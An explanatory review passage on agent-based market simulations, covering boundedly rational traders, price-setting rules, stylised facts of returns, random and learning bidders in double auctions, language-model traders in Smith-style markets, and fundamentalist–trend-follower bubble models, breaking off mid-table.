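# Simulated markets of boundedly rational traders, and their use for testing AI agents that trade and bid

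## What a simulated market is and what limited foresight means

An agent-based model is a computer simulation that works out each participant's actions separately and produces an overall result from their interactions. In a market model, the participants are software traders, each with some money, some shares and a rule for buying and selling, and the main result of interest is how the price changes over time. Economists and physicists have used such models for decades to study bubbles, crashes and the rules of exchanges. Researchers now also use AI systems as traders, both programs that learn to trade by trial and error and large language models that read market information and choose what to buy.

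Almost all of these traders are boundedly rational, which means that they make decisions with limited information, memory, computation or foresight. One reason is realism, and Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, add a practical one. Perfectly rational traders keep the equations of a mathematical model manageable, but to simulate them a computer has to find each trader's best action given what all the others do. In a complicated market that calculation is often infeasible, whereas a rule of thumb takes very little computation.

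### The parts of a market model

The economists Kim and Markowitz published an early example in 1989. They wanted to know whether a popular hedging strategy could have destabilised the market in the crash of 19 October 1987, when US share prices fell by about a fifth in one day. *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (Cristelli, Pietronero and Zaccaria, 2011) describes the model's two kinds of trader. A "rebalancer" keeps half its wealth in shares and half in cash. A "portfolio insurer" sets a floor under its wealth and holds shares worth a fixed multiple of its wealth above the floor.

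Suppose a rebalancer and an insurer each start with $50 in shares and $50 in cash, and the insurer has a floor of $75 and a multiple of 2. If the share price rises by 10%, each holds $55 in shares and has $105 in total. The rebalancer's target is half of that, $52.50, so it sells $2.50 of shares. The insurer's target is twice the $30 it has above its floor, or $60, so it buys $5 of shares. Rebalancers therefore dampen price movements while insurers amplify them, and in the simulations volatility rose with the proportion of insurers.

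Later models have the same parts: agents that follow rules, a trading institution (the procedure that turns their orders into trades and a price), and the information the agents see, in this case little more than the standing orders and their own accounts. They also have a feedback loop, in which the agents' decisions and the price change each other.

A modeller also has to decide when each trader acts. The program can let every trader act once per period, draw traders at random so that some act twice and others not at all, or have each trader act at its own random times. Axtell and Farmer report that this choice changes the results of some models, and that there is very little data on how real participants time their actions.

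Given the same starting conditions and random numbers, the program produces the same history every time. A run therefore proves that its rules are enough to produce the outcome, but not that they are necessary. Researchers repeat the run with new random numbers to find out how typical the outcome is.

### Three ways of setting the price

Suppose a stock last traded at $100, and at that price traders want to buy 60 shares and sell 40. For each dollar the price rises, they want to buy 5 fewer shares and sell 5 more.

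Under market clearing, the program finds the price at which purchases equal sales. A $2 rise lowers purchases to 50 and raises sales to 50, so everybody trades at the new price of $102. Most economic theory assumes something like this, without describing how a market reaches that price.

A price-impact rule sets the new price without a search. The program counts the excess demand at the old price, here 20 shares, and moves the price by an amount that grows with it. In its simulations, *Heterogeneity and feedback in an agent-based market model* (Ghoulmié, 2004) sets the return (strictly, the change in the logarithm of the price) equal to excess demand per trader divided by a constant, the market depth. With 100 traders and a depth of 10, the return is 0.2 / 10 = 0.02, and the price rises from $100 to about $102.02. With a depth of 40, the same orders raise it only to $100.50. The modeller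 chooses the depth, and someone outside the model, usually an imagined dealer, has to supply the 20 missing shares.

A limit order book comes closest to how stock exchanges work. It is a list of standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. An incoming order trades against the best-priced offers first and, among offers at the same price, against the oldest. Suppose the book holds 8 shares for sale at $101, 7 at $102 and 10 at $104. A trader who wants 20 shares at once buys the 8, the 7 and 5 of those at $104, paying an average of $102.10 per share and leaving the last traded price at $104. The result therefore depends on who has offers in the book at that moment and on the sequence in which orders arrive.

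Measurements of real markets give some guidance on how far an order should move the price. Axtell and Farmer describe a square-root law for the average price impact under normal conditions:

price change ≈ K × volatility × √(order size / trading volume)

K is a constant near 1 that varies from market to market. If K is 1 and a share has a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume would shift the price by about 0.2%. An order four times as large would shift it only twice as far. Ghoulmié used a straight line because he had no measured curve.

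### Rational expectations and bounded rationality

Bounded rationality is opposed to the theory of rational expectations. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If the theory forecast prices much better than the firms did, an insider could profit by speculating on the difference or selling the forecasts, and this opportunity would disappear only once the firms' combined expectation matched the theory. Muth argued that individual errors have a negligible effect as long as they are not strongly correlated with one another, so his proposal does not require every firm to forecast well.

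If investors in a share market have rational expectations, the price of a share should equal its fundamental value, which is the present value of the dividends they expect. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 when the interest rate is 5%. Only news should change the price. The economist Thomas Sargent explains that investors search all sources of information, including past price patterns, and that the price, adjusted for dividends and discounting, follows a random walk, which means that today's adjusted price is the best forecast of tomorrow's.

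Herbert Simon thought the classical theory assumed people were far more rational than they are. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he called the theory's ideal "omniscient" rationality and contrasted it with how people satisfice, settling for a good enough decision that takes a reasonable amount of computation. Muth, who thought economic models assumed too little rationality, had earlier named Simon as his opponent on this point.

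Simon also objected to judging a theory of decisions by aggregate data alone. When the price of a good rises, a budget can buy less, and that alone pushes demand down under a wide range of decision rules, some quite irrational. The fall in demand therefore does not by itself show that buyers maximise their utility, though economists had read it that way. Simon proposed observing people as they make decisions.

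Models of bounded rationality have a weakness too. Unlike perfect rationality, which takes only one form, bounded rationality can take endlessly many, and Axtell and Farmer repeat an old worry about getting lost in a "wilderness of bounded rationality". Muth's condition narrows the search a little. Errors move the price when many traders make the same one at once, so it matters most that a modeller gets right what the traders have in common.

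### Physicists and the stylised facts

Physicists took up the subject in the 1990s, partly because banks were hiring physics graduates and some professors wanted to train them. *Physicists Attempt to Scale the Ivory Towers of Finance* (Farmer, 1999), written by a physicist who had co-founded a trading firm, also describes the hope that statistical physics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave together, might work for crowds of traders. Cristelli and colleagues point to data and computing power. Around 1990, market records became easy to get in electronic form, in quantities that physicists otherwise saw only at large particle accelerators.

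The rational theory also had trouble explaining the crash of 1987, since no news of matching size accompanied it. Axtell and Farmer recount a study by Cutler, Poterba and Summers, who examined the 100 largest daily moves of the S&P 500 share index between 1946 and 1987 and could match only about a third of them to real news from outside the market. Economists were still very sceptical of the physicists. Farmer concedes that this scepticism had some justification, as many of the physicists knew little of the economics literature.

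Modellers try to reproduce stylised facts, which are statistical regularities in the returns of most traded assets. *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) lists eleven of them, and modellers still use that list. Three of the eleven recur often.

Returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A Boston University group whose work Farmer reviews studied about 40 million records of five-minute returns on 1,000 US companies. It found that the chance of exceeding a given size falls roughly with the cube of that size, so a large move becomes about eight times rarer when its size doubles. Under a normal distribution, a move of ten standard deviations is more than ten thousand trillion times rarer than a move of five.

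Volatility comes in clusters. Large price moves tend to follow large ones, in either direction, and small moves tend to follow small ones. The sizes of moves stay positively correlated for weeks or months, but the correlation between past and future returns is close to zero beyond the first 15 to 30 minutes. A trader can therefore have good reason to expect a turbulent day tomorrow without knowing whether to buy.

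*International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy, 2025) tested all eleven of these regularities on data going back to 1871 and found support for seven, including fat tails and volatility clustering. The near-zero correlation of returns held in traditional markets but not in minute-by-minute prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum. The paper also cites an earlier test on the Dow Jones shares, from October 2018 to March 2019, which found evidence for eight.

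Agent-based models do well by this standard. According to Safari and colleagues, the random process behind the Black–Scholes formula, the classic method of pricing options, reproduces two of the eleven facts, while one agent-based model reproduces ten. This is weaker evidence for a model than it looks, because traders following very simple rules can also produce some of the facts, as they do in Ghoulmié's model. Each day all his traders receive the same random news signal, and a trader buys or sells one share only if the signal exceeds a personal threshold. The price then moves by the impact rule. Afterwards between one in a thousand and one in ten traders, chosen at random, reset their thresholds to the size of the latest return. The traders don't imitate each other, follow trends or know a fundamental value, yet over 10,000 simulated days the returns show clustered volatility and no correlation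 in direction.

Other modellers get clustered volatility from traders who switch between strategies, or from investors who trade with borrowed money. Matching the stylised facts therefore doesn't show which mechanism is at work in a real market. Simon made the same complaint about demand curves, and Farmer made it in 1999, when he argued that it had become easy to produce realistic returns but was still hard to find out which factors drive them in real markets.

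### Four limits on foresight

Ghoulmié's traders are short-sighted in every respect. The respects are separate, though, and a trader can be weak in one and strong in another.

A trader's memory is how much of the past it uses to make a decision. A trader in Ghoulmié's model remembers only one number, the size of the return on the day it last updated its threshold.

The forecasting horizon is how far ahead a trader predicts. Estimating an asset's fundamental value requires forecasting its dividends into the indefinite future. A trader who predicts only whether the price will be higher tomorrow has a horizon of one day, no matter how many past prices they remember.

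A trader's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its present actions. This is foresight in the strict sense, and a trader can predict the market well without having it. For example, a fund with a million shares to sell may forecast the market well for months ahead and still sell too many this morning, because it ignores how its own orders will lower the price it gets for the rest.

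Finally, traders differ in how deeply they reason about others. A "best reply" player chooses whatever would have been best against its opponent's previous move. A player one level deeper expects the opponent to do that and responds accordingly. Economists call this level-k reasoning. Deeper reasoning may not make a market more stable. Axtell and Farmer summarise work by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer on games with many possible moves and opposed interests. In these games, best-reply players tend to cycle and seldom reach a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone), and level-k and reinforcement learners mostly failed to settle too.

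Foresight is hard to build into software traders for the same reason that prediction is hard in real markets. Each trader would need a model of the other traders, who have models of their own. Axtell and Farmer suggest that some agents could themselves run agent-based models, but modellers have rarely tried this.

### Putting a number on the planning horizon

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earned more reward. It expresses the planning horizon through a discount factor, the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent puts on next period's reward relative to this period's. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 today, 0.9 next period, 0.81 the period after, and so on. Call the value of receiving 1 in every period for ever S. Everything after the first payment is worth 0.9 × S, so S = 1 + 0.9S, which gives

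S = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless stream of equal rewards counts for as much as ten undiscounted ones, which is why people usually say that this factor gives an effective horizon of about ten periods. Rewards after the first ten periods still carry 0.9¹⁰ of the total weight, or about 35%. A factor of 0.99 extends the horizon to about 100 periods, and a factor of 0 counts only the present reward. The length of a period matters just as much, since ten periods can be ten days or ten seconds.

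Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a common way to train such an agent. The program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation. After every step it corrects one entry:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount factor × best next value − old value)

The "best next value" is the highest entry in the table for the agent's new situation. Suppose the old value is 1, the reward is 2, the best next value is 3, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. Judging by the latest experience alone, the action is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, which is 3.7 more than the old value. The program adds a tenth of that difference to the old value, which gives 1 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 1.37.

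The agent's foresight comes from the table entry of 3, which already sums up rewards from later periods. Over many repetitions, the updates carry the value of a distant consequence back, one step at a time, to the action that led to it. The program never forecasts a price and has no model of its rivals. A high discount factor does not guarantee planning. If the table distinguishes situations only by today's price, the agent cannot learn to respond to yesterday's. When several Q-learners trade together, each one's environment changes as the others learn, so the standard proof that the values converge, which assumes a fixed environment, no longer applies.

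### Language models as traders

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, describes how these agents are usually built. The program gathers prices, news or charts, adds records of earlier decisions from memory, has the model reason to a decision, and turns the answer into an order. It then stores the outcome in memory for the next round.

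Anyone can read a hand-coded trader's foresight from its code. For a Q-learner, the designer sets the discount factor and the trader learns its strategy through training. A language model has already learned from material such as textbook accounts of fundamental value and histories of past crashes, and no single setting fixes its planning horizon. Nor does a profitable trade automatically change the model. In the simplest designs, only its input text changes from round to round, although Xia and colleagues also cover systems that developers retrain, some by reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore have to infer an LLM agent's foresight by varying its instructions, its memory and the market around it, and observing how its trades change. The agent's written reasons are another clue, but Xia and colleagues note that making those reasons match the agent's actions takes careful design.

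Most of what people know about the trading skill of such agents comes from a different kind of test. Xia and colleagues count 80 systems that produced tradable actions and went through what they call closed-loop evaluation, and 47 of those studies reported explicit transaction costs. Their definition includes backtests, in which an agent trades against recorded prices. Those prices ordinarily do not react to the agent's orders, which hardly matters for one agent with a small account. But if thousands of agents send the same order, they move the price they are all responding to, and a plain backtest leaves that out.

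## Buyers and sellers in a double auction: random bidders, people and language models

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices. In the continuous version, which most stock exchanges use, they can do so at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a buyer's bid reaches a seller's asking price. The older of the two offers sets the price. If a seller is already asking $7 and a buyer bids $7.50, they trade at $7.

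Suppose three buyers each want one unit of a good and value it at $10, $8 and $5. Three sellers each have one unit, at a cost of $3, $6 and $9. At a price of $7, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, so $7 is an equilibrium price, as is any other price between $6 and $8. The $10 and $8 buyers trade with the $3 and $6 sellers, and the total gain from trade is (10 + 8) − (3 + 6) = $9, the most that any set of trades can yield.

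Allocative efficiency is the share of this maximum that the traders realise. Suppose the $5 buyer trades first and buys from the $3 seller, a gain of $2. The $10 buyer then buys from the $6 seller, a gain of $4. That leaves the $8 buyer and the $9 seller, who can't agree on a price. The total gain is $6, so the efficiency is 67%.

Prices don't affect this calculation. If the $10 buyer pays the $3 seller $9.50, well above equilibrium, the gain from that trade is still $7, because the price only divides that gain between them. A market can therefore be fully efficient even when prices vary widely.

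### Smith's classroom markets

Edward Chamberlin published a classroom experiment in 1948 in which students walked around and bargained in pairs. Prices did not settle at the equilibrium, and Chamberlin concluded that competitive theory was inadequate, as *Fast Convergence in the Double Oral Auction* (2015) recounts. Vernon Smith thought the theory should be tested in a more favourable setting. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), he had his students call out bids and offers to the whole room, and repeated the market over several trading periods so that they could learn from experience.

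In Smith's first test, 11 buyers and 11 sellers each received a card with a private limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. The limits on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At the equilibrium price of $2.00, six trades would produce a total gain of $7.50. Nothing forced the traders to reach this outcome. Smith pointed out that all 11 pairs could trade if each buyer bought from the seller with the same limit, in which case nobody would gain anything.

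He measured the spread of prices with a "coefficient of convergence":

α = 100 × (standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium price) / (equilibrium price)

Over five periods α fell from 11.8 to 3.5, so the typical distance of prices from $2.00 shrank from about 24 cents to 7. The average price rose from $1.80 to $2.03. Smith did not report efficiency, but it can be worked out from his records for the last two periods. In the fifth, all six buyers with limits of $2.00 or more traded with all six sellers with limits of $2.00 or less, so efficiency was 100%. In the fourth, one extra buyer and one extra seller also traded. Prices never went below $1.70 or above $2.25, so the extra buyer must have held the $1.75 card and the extra seller the $2.25 card. Including them cost the market 50 cents, which gives an efficiency of 93%.

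Prices also converged in most of Smith's other tests. They clearly failed to converge when he let only sellers name prices. After the first period, prices stayed below equilibrium and their spread grew. In another test, every seller had the same limit, $3.10, and prices stayed about 20 cents above it. The profits in that test were imaginary, and sellers saw little point in trading without any. When Smith repeated the design with real money, every trade in the third period was at $3.10.

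### Random bidders

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder later replaced the people with programs that bid at random. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the idea came from a course on program trading he set up after the 1987 crash. His students wrote trading programs and asked him for one to compete against, and he and Gode wrote one in a single line of code.

Gode and Sunder (1993) tested two versions of these "zero-intelligence" traders in markets of 12 traders. An unconstrained trader picks a whole number from 1 to 200 as its price, with equal probability. A constrained trader also picks at random, but only from prices at which it would not lose money. Neither version has any memory or uses information about the market. Ladley (2012) reports in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that efficiency was close to 99% for both business students and the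 constrained programs, and no more than about 90% for the unconstrained programs. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the constrained programs' high efficiency.

Most of the market's efficiency comes from the constraint. A market can lose gains when people trade at a loss, when they miss profitable trades, or when the wrong people trade. The constraint prevents the first kind of loss. In the example with six traders, an unconstrained buyer who values the good at $5 might pay $7 to a seller whose cost is $9, which would destroy $4 of value.

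It also helps the right traders get the deals. Suppose a seller is asking $4. A buyer who values the good at $10 and bids a random amount between $0 and $10 will meet that price 60% of the time, while a $5 buyer bidding between $0 and $5 will meet it only 20% of the time. If the asking price is above $5, the $5 buyer can't trade at all. A low-value buyer is likely to displace a high-value one only if their values are close, and then the loss is small.

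Random bidders rarely miss a profitable trade for good, because they keep drawing new prices, and a buyer and seller who could profit from trading eventually draw prices that cross. In the worst case of a simple model, Sunder puts expected efficiency at 50% after one round of bids and 81% when bidding continues.

Gode and Sunder called the rule a budget constraint and attributed the result to the market. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that an exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because that value is private. They argue that the rule instead describes a trader who refuses to trade at a loss, which is a minimal form of rationality. They are right, and this matters for software agents because an exchange can't supply that restraint if the agent lacks it. Sunder's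 broader point still holds, though, since refusing to trade at a loss is very far from maximising profit.

The constrained programs' prices were much less impressive than their efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat simulated 150 trading periods and found that prices had a median standard deviation of 8.53, against 1.70 in markets of people. Prices tend to approach the equilibrium within a period, because high-value buyers and low-cost sellers usually trade early and leave behind traders whose limits are near the equilibrium price. When the next period starts, all the traders return and prices scatter again. Prices are no more predictable in the tenth period than in the first, so it's hard to agree with Gode and Sunder that the narrowing within each period counts as convergence.

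### A little learning

Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that random bidding brings even the average price to equilibrium only for certain supply and demand curves, in particular symmetric ones, and that probability theory predicts the size of the error in other cases.

Suppose five sellers each have a cost of $50 and three buyers each value the good at $150. The equilibrium price is $50, since at any higher price two sellers are left over and would rather undercut than sell nothing. Random sellers ask anything from $50 to $200, without trying to undercut each other. No trade can happen below $50, so the average price must be above $50. Yet each trade produces a gain of $100 at any price, so the market is fully efficient once all three buyers have bought.

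Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a trader called ZIP, for "zero-intelligence-plus". It starts with a random profit margin, raises the margin when recent deals indicate that it could have got a better price, and lowers the margin when it is in danger of missing a deal. This needs hardly any memory and no plan. Groups of ZIP traders came significantly closer to the human data than random bidders did. Gjerstad and Shachat report a similar result for another simple learner, which uses past offers to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted. Its median standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as for people.

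Learning can also improve efficiency, depending on whether traders draw new offers after each trade. In Gode and Sunder's version, every trade cancelled all standing offers, and the traders then drew new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these repeated draws and finds that refusing bad deals is then no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning sharply improved efficiency without the repeated draws but slightly reduced it with them.

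### Language models in Smith's market

*Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) notes that Smith's method came to dominate research on automated trading agents. Researchers have now applied it to language models. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024), Jia and Yuan gave the cards from Smith's first test to 22 separate sessions of GPT-4. They concluded that language models, unlike people, could not reach equilibrium, and that this was because the models did not learn from one round to the next.

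Jia and Yuan's results are better than this suggests. The agents made six trades in four of the five rounds and five in the other, at average prices between $2.02 and $2.20. Jia and Yuan base their argument largely on a coefficient of convergence that jumped from 4.17 to 20 and ended at 2.67. But in every round the coefficient matches, apart from rounding, the gap in cents between the average price and $2.00, so it doesn't seem to be Smith's measure of spread. They also reported only one session.

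Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran a more careful version. They kept the same 22 limits and five rounds, and repeated the experiment ten times with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At each turn, a program randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded and gave it the option of making an offer. Any offer had to beat the best one on the agent's own side of the market. A round lasted at most 300 turns.

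The agents saw the best bid and offer, the history of the market and their own past actions, but were not told the equilibrium price. They were instructed to maximise profit and never to trade at a loss, though the exchange allowed such trades.

The table compares the first round with the fifth. The model figures are averages over ten runs, and Smith's are from his single test.

| Traders | Trades (equilibrium: 6) | Average price (equilibrium: $2.00) | α | Efficiency |
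|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8 → 3.5 | not reported → 100% (calculated above) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47% → 67% |

Only the smallest model improved the way people do, and after five rounds its prices were about as spread out as those of Smith's students in their first round. GPT-5.4's efficiency went up and down between rounds, with a low of 36% in the fourth. Struski and colleagues warn against concluding that smaller models trade better, since they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size.

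Haggling was the immediate cause of the lost gains. Most improved offers beat the previous one by a single cent, the smallest change that secures first place in the queue. Closing a gap of $1 this way takes about 100 of the round's 300 turns. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap had almost vanished, and many rounds ended before that happened. Gemini agents would close a gap of about 50 cents in one step to get a deal, so they made more trades than GPT-5.4 agents, but at widely scattered prices.

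GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a seller than as a buyer. More than 90% of its sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Sellers also submitted about three times as many orders as buyers. Supply and demand in this market are symmetric, so the difference must come from the model. This difference probably also explains why prices stayed above $2.00, since the buyers made most of the concessions.

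GPT-5.4 agents also behaved oddly at the start of a run, nearly always opening at their own limit when the other side had made the first offer. This gave up all their profit before any bargaining, though they could have opened with a more ambitious price and revised it later at little risk. In other situations they haggled over single cents, so they were not following a consistent plan.

Part of the shortfall may come from the set-up. The instructions mentioned a cap on orders but didn't give the number, so an agent couldn't tell how many chances it had left. Smith called for final bids before closing each period, and Jia and Yuan's program issued up to three such reminders. In both experiments the number of trades was close to six. But GPT-5.4 mini did as well without any warning, so the hidden cap can't fully explain the shortfall. Struski and colleagues accept that a longer round might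 have produced more trades, but they count slowness as a failing in itself.

### Efficiency without foresight

A program with no memory or foresight reached 99%, which seems strange when GPT-5.4 got 67% at best. The comparison is rough, because Struski and colleagues did not run random bidders in their own market, and Gode and Sunder's had different supply and demand curves and a different time limit. Still, the one-cent steps suggest a plausible reason for the gap. A random buyer never holds out for a slightly better price, such as $1.99 instead of $2. If its limit is $3 and it sees an asking price of $2, it will accept one time in three, because a third of its possible bids are above $2.

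Holding out can be sensible for one trader if the others give in. In these markets every trader was a copy of the same model, so when one held out nearly all of them did, and the trades didn't happen. Muth's argument that individual errors hardly matter doesn't cover this case. A market that mixed several models might do better, but Struski and colleagues did not test one. Efficiency is therefore an unreliable measure of how clever the individual traders are.

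Price convergence is a harder test because traders have to remember something from one period to the next. Random bidders fail it, while ZIP traders largely pass with a very short memory. The language models had the complete history, but only GPT-5.4 mini used it consistently. The average price alone can be misleading. GPT-5.4's first-round average was exactly $2.00, but its market realised less than half of the possible gains.

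None of this requires traders to look far ahead. Smith's buyers could not resell what they bought, so a unit was worth the value printed on the buyer's card. If they could resell it, its value would depend on what someone might pay later, and even human traders often produce bubbles in markets for such long-lived assets.

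## Fundamental traders and trend followers: bubbles, crashes and fat tails

Traders can resell a share, so its price today depends on their forecasts of its later price. Many market models divide traders by how they make this forecast. A fundamental trader expects the price to return to fundamental value, so they buy below that value and sell above it. A trend follower, or "chartist", expects recent price movements to continue. Trend followers create positive feedback, in which expecting a higher price helps to produce one.

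*Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model* (2025) analyses a model in which the price converges to value in the long run if fundamental traders dominate, but may oscillate if trend followers are strong enough. Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, let the balance between the two groups change by having traders pick whichever forecasting rule has recently earned more. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) uses their model as a test case for methods of fitting such models to data.

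### The price when forecasts differ

Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, derives the model step by step. Traders can hold a safe asset, which turns $1 into R dollars each period, or a share that pays an uncertain dividend. They look one period ahead and weigh the expected gain against the risk:

shares wanted = (expected price + expected dividend − R × current price) / (risk aversion × variance)

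If the result is negative, the trader sells short, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. All traders agree on the risk and the expected dividend, and disagree only about next period's price.

Brock and Hommes set the outside supply of shares to zero, so every share that one trader owns is one that another has sold short. The market clears when total demand is zero, which requires

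R × current price = average over all traders of (expected price + expected dividend).

If everyone expects the price to equal its fundamental value p*, this becomes R × p* = p* + dividend, so p* is the dividend divided by R − 1. In the example that follows, R is 1.1, which means an interest rate of 10%. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the dividend. Write x for the deviation of the price from p*, n₁ and n₂ for the fractions of fundamental traders and trend followers, and f₁ and f₂ for their forecasts of next period's deviation. Then

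R × x(t) = n₁ × f₁ + n₂ × f₂.

Fundamental traders forecast a deviation of zero. Trend followers multiply the last deviation they have seen, x(t−1), by a trend coefficient g, here 1.2. They know the fundamental value too, but if the share was $1 too expensive last period, they expect it to be $1.20 too expensive next period. With these forecasts the equation becomes

x(t) = (1.2 / 1.1) × n₂ × x(t−1).

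If half the traders follow trends, a deviation of $1 shrinks to 55 cents in one period. If all of them do, it grows to $1.09. The deviation grows whenever trend followers make up more than 91.7% (1.1/1.2) of the market.

### Switching to what just paid

Each rule's score is the profit it made in the latest period:

U(t) = [x(t) − R × x(t−1)] × [forecast of x(t) − R × x(t−1)] / (risk aversion × variance) − C

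The first bracket is how much more a share earned than the safe asset, excluding random dividend news. The second bracket, divided by risk aversion times variance, is the number of shares held. C is the cost of using the rule. Fundamental traders pay 1 per period for research, and trend followers pay nothing.

Traders then choose according to a logit rule, a standard formula for choices that depend on noisy comparisons:

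n₂ = e^(βU₂) / (e^(βU₁) + e^(βU₂))

The scores come from the previous period, and β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0, traders ignore profits and split evenly across the rules. As β rises, more of them move to the better-scoring rule, and at infinite β all of them use it.

When the price is exactly right, both rules forecast a deviation of zero and neither makes a trading profit, so the scores are −1 for fundamental traders and 0 for trend followers. The logit rule then gives n₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)), which exceeds 1.1/1.2, or 11/12, when β is above ln 11, about 2.40. At β = 2, trend followers make up 88% of the market and a small deviation shrinks by 4% per period. At β = 3, they make up 95% and it grows by 4% per period. Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, put the threshold at about 2.37 in a computed diagram.

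The market is less stable when traders respond more sharply to profits, because research pays only when the price is wrong. When the price is right, research costs money and earns nothing, so these traders stop doing it, even though their research had kept the price right. Each trader's choice is sensible, since it hardly affects the price on its own.

Hommes gives a similar example from farming. Farmers must decide how much to grow one period before they sell, and can buy a perfect price forecast or assume for free that the last price will repeat. Suppose supply responds to price 1.5 times as strongly as demand. If all farmers use the free rule, a price $1 too high makes them grow too much, so the next price is $1.50 too low and the one after that is $2.25 too high. Eventually their mistakes cost more than the forecast, most farmers buy it, and the price settles. Then they stop paying for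 it and the swings return.

### A bubble and its collapse

In the share market, when β is slightly above 2.40, the price settles above or below fundamental value instead of swinging. At either level, trend followers make up exactly 11/12 of the market. Hommes and Wagener find that these levels also become unstable once β passes about 3.33.

They illustrate the next stage with β = 3.6. If risk aversion times variance equals 1 and there are no random disturbances, the equations take about 15 periods to carry the deviation from 1.00 up to a peak of 1.88. The fall is much faster:

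| Periods after the peak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from fundamental value | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.72 | 1.43 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Trend followers | 92% | 90% | 86% | 76% | 47% | 7% |

Trend followers lose money throughout the rise. An overpriced share pays too small a dividend for its price, so the price's deviation from fundamental value must grow by 10% per period for the share to match the safe asset's return. In this model the deviation can grow by at most 9.1%, even if everyone follows the trend. Fundamental traders, who have sold short, gain from this, but their gain increases roughly with the square of the deviation and is at first smaller than the cost of research. Once the gain is large enough, trend followers begin to switch to fundamental trading. This slows the rise and increases the remaining trend followers' losses, so more of them switch and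 the price crashes. Within two periods of the crash, research again costs more than it earns, and 97% of traders follow the trend. When Hommes and Wagener add small random disturbances, the market moves irregularly between bubbles above fundamental value and slumps below it.

These traders plan one period ahead and judge a rule by one period's profit. According to Hommes and Wagener, Brock and Hommes found in *Rational Animal Spirits* that a longer memory, which gives more weight to older profits, leads to instability in much the same way as a higher β.

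The cycles don't depend on the cost of research either. Hommes and Wagener describe a market with fundamental traders, optimists who always expect a price above fundamental value, and pessimists who always expect one below it, where all three rules are free to use. The price still cycles when β is high. In the limit of infinite β, it repeats every four periods and all three groups earn the same on average. Hommes and Wagener take this as a counterexample to Milton Friedman's argument that irrational speculators lose money to rational ones and so disappear.

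A version with four rules is weaker evidence against Friedman's argument. Fundamental traders grow richer on average and the others grow poorer, but traders keep returning to the losing rules because these do well during a bubble. Friedman's mechanism requires losses to reduce a trader's influence on the price, which can't happen in this model because the size of a trader's order doesn't depend on wealth.

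Returns in the four-rule version are chaotic, meaning that fixed rules generate them but tiny differences soon grow large. Past returns have almost no correlation with future ones, but without noise, a method that looks for similar patterns in the past still forecasts returns fairly well. As Hommes and Wagener add noise, the method's errors rise quickly, and even the end of a bubble becomes hard to predict.

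The threshold for trend following also appears in another model. Bayraktar, Horst and Sircar (2008), in *Queueing Theoretic Approaches to Financial Price Fluctuations*, describe a theorem by Föllmer, Horst and Kirman about a market in which traders choose at random among financial "gurus", favouring those whose advice has earned more. Prices can move away from fundamental value, but if trend chasing is weak enough they have a single long-run distribution, so averages over a long enough record don't depend on the starting price.

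Investors seem to chase recent performance. Hommes and Wagener cite records from the fund company Vanguard, where new retirement savers put 58% of their money into shares in 1992, 74% in 2000 after years of rising prices, and 54% in 2002 after prices fell. They also fitted a two-rule model to yearly S&P 500 data and concluded that good news about the internet triggered the bubble of the late 1990s and that trend following may have strongly amplified it.

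### More rules, fitted to human forecasts

Mikhail Anufriev and Cars Hommes extended the approach in 2012 with what they call a heuristic switching model. They took its four rules from the forecasts of people in laboratory markets. Suppose the price has just risen from $50 to $54, its average so far is $52, and a trader's previous forecast was $50. The rules then give these forecasts:

| Rule | How it works | Forecast |
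|---|---|---|
| Adaptive expectations | Move the old forecast 65% of the way to the last price | $52.60 |
| Weak trend following | Add 40% of the last change to the last price | $55.60 |
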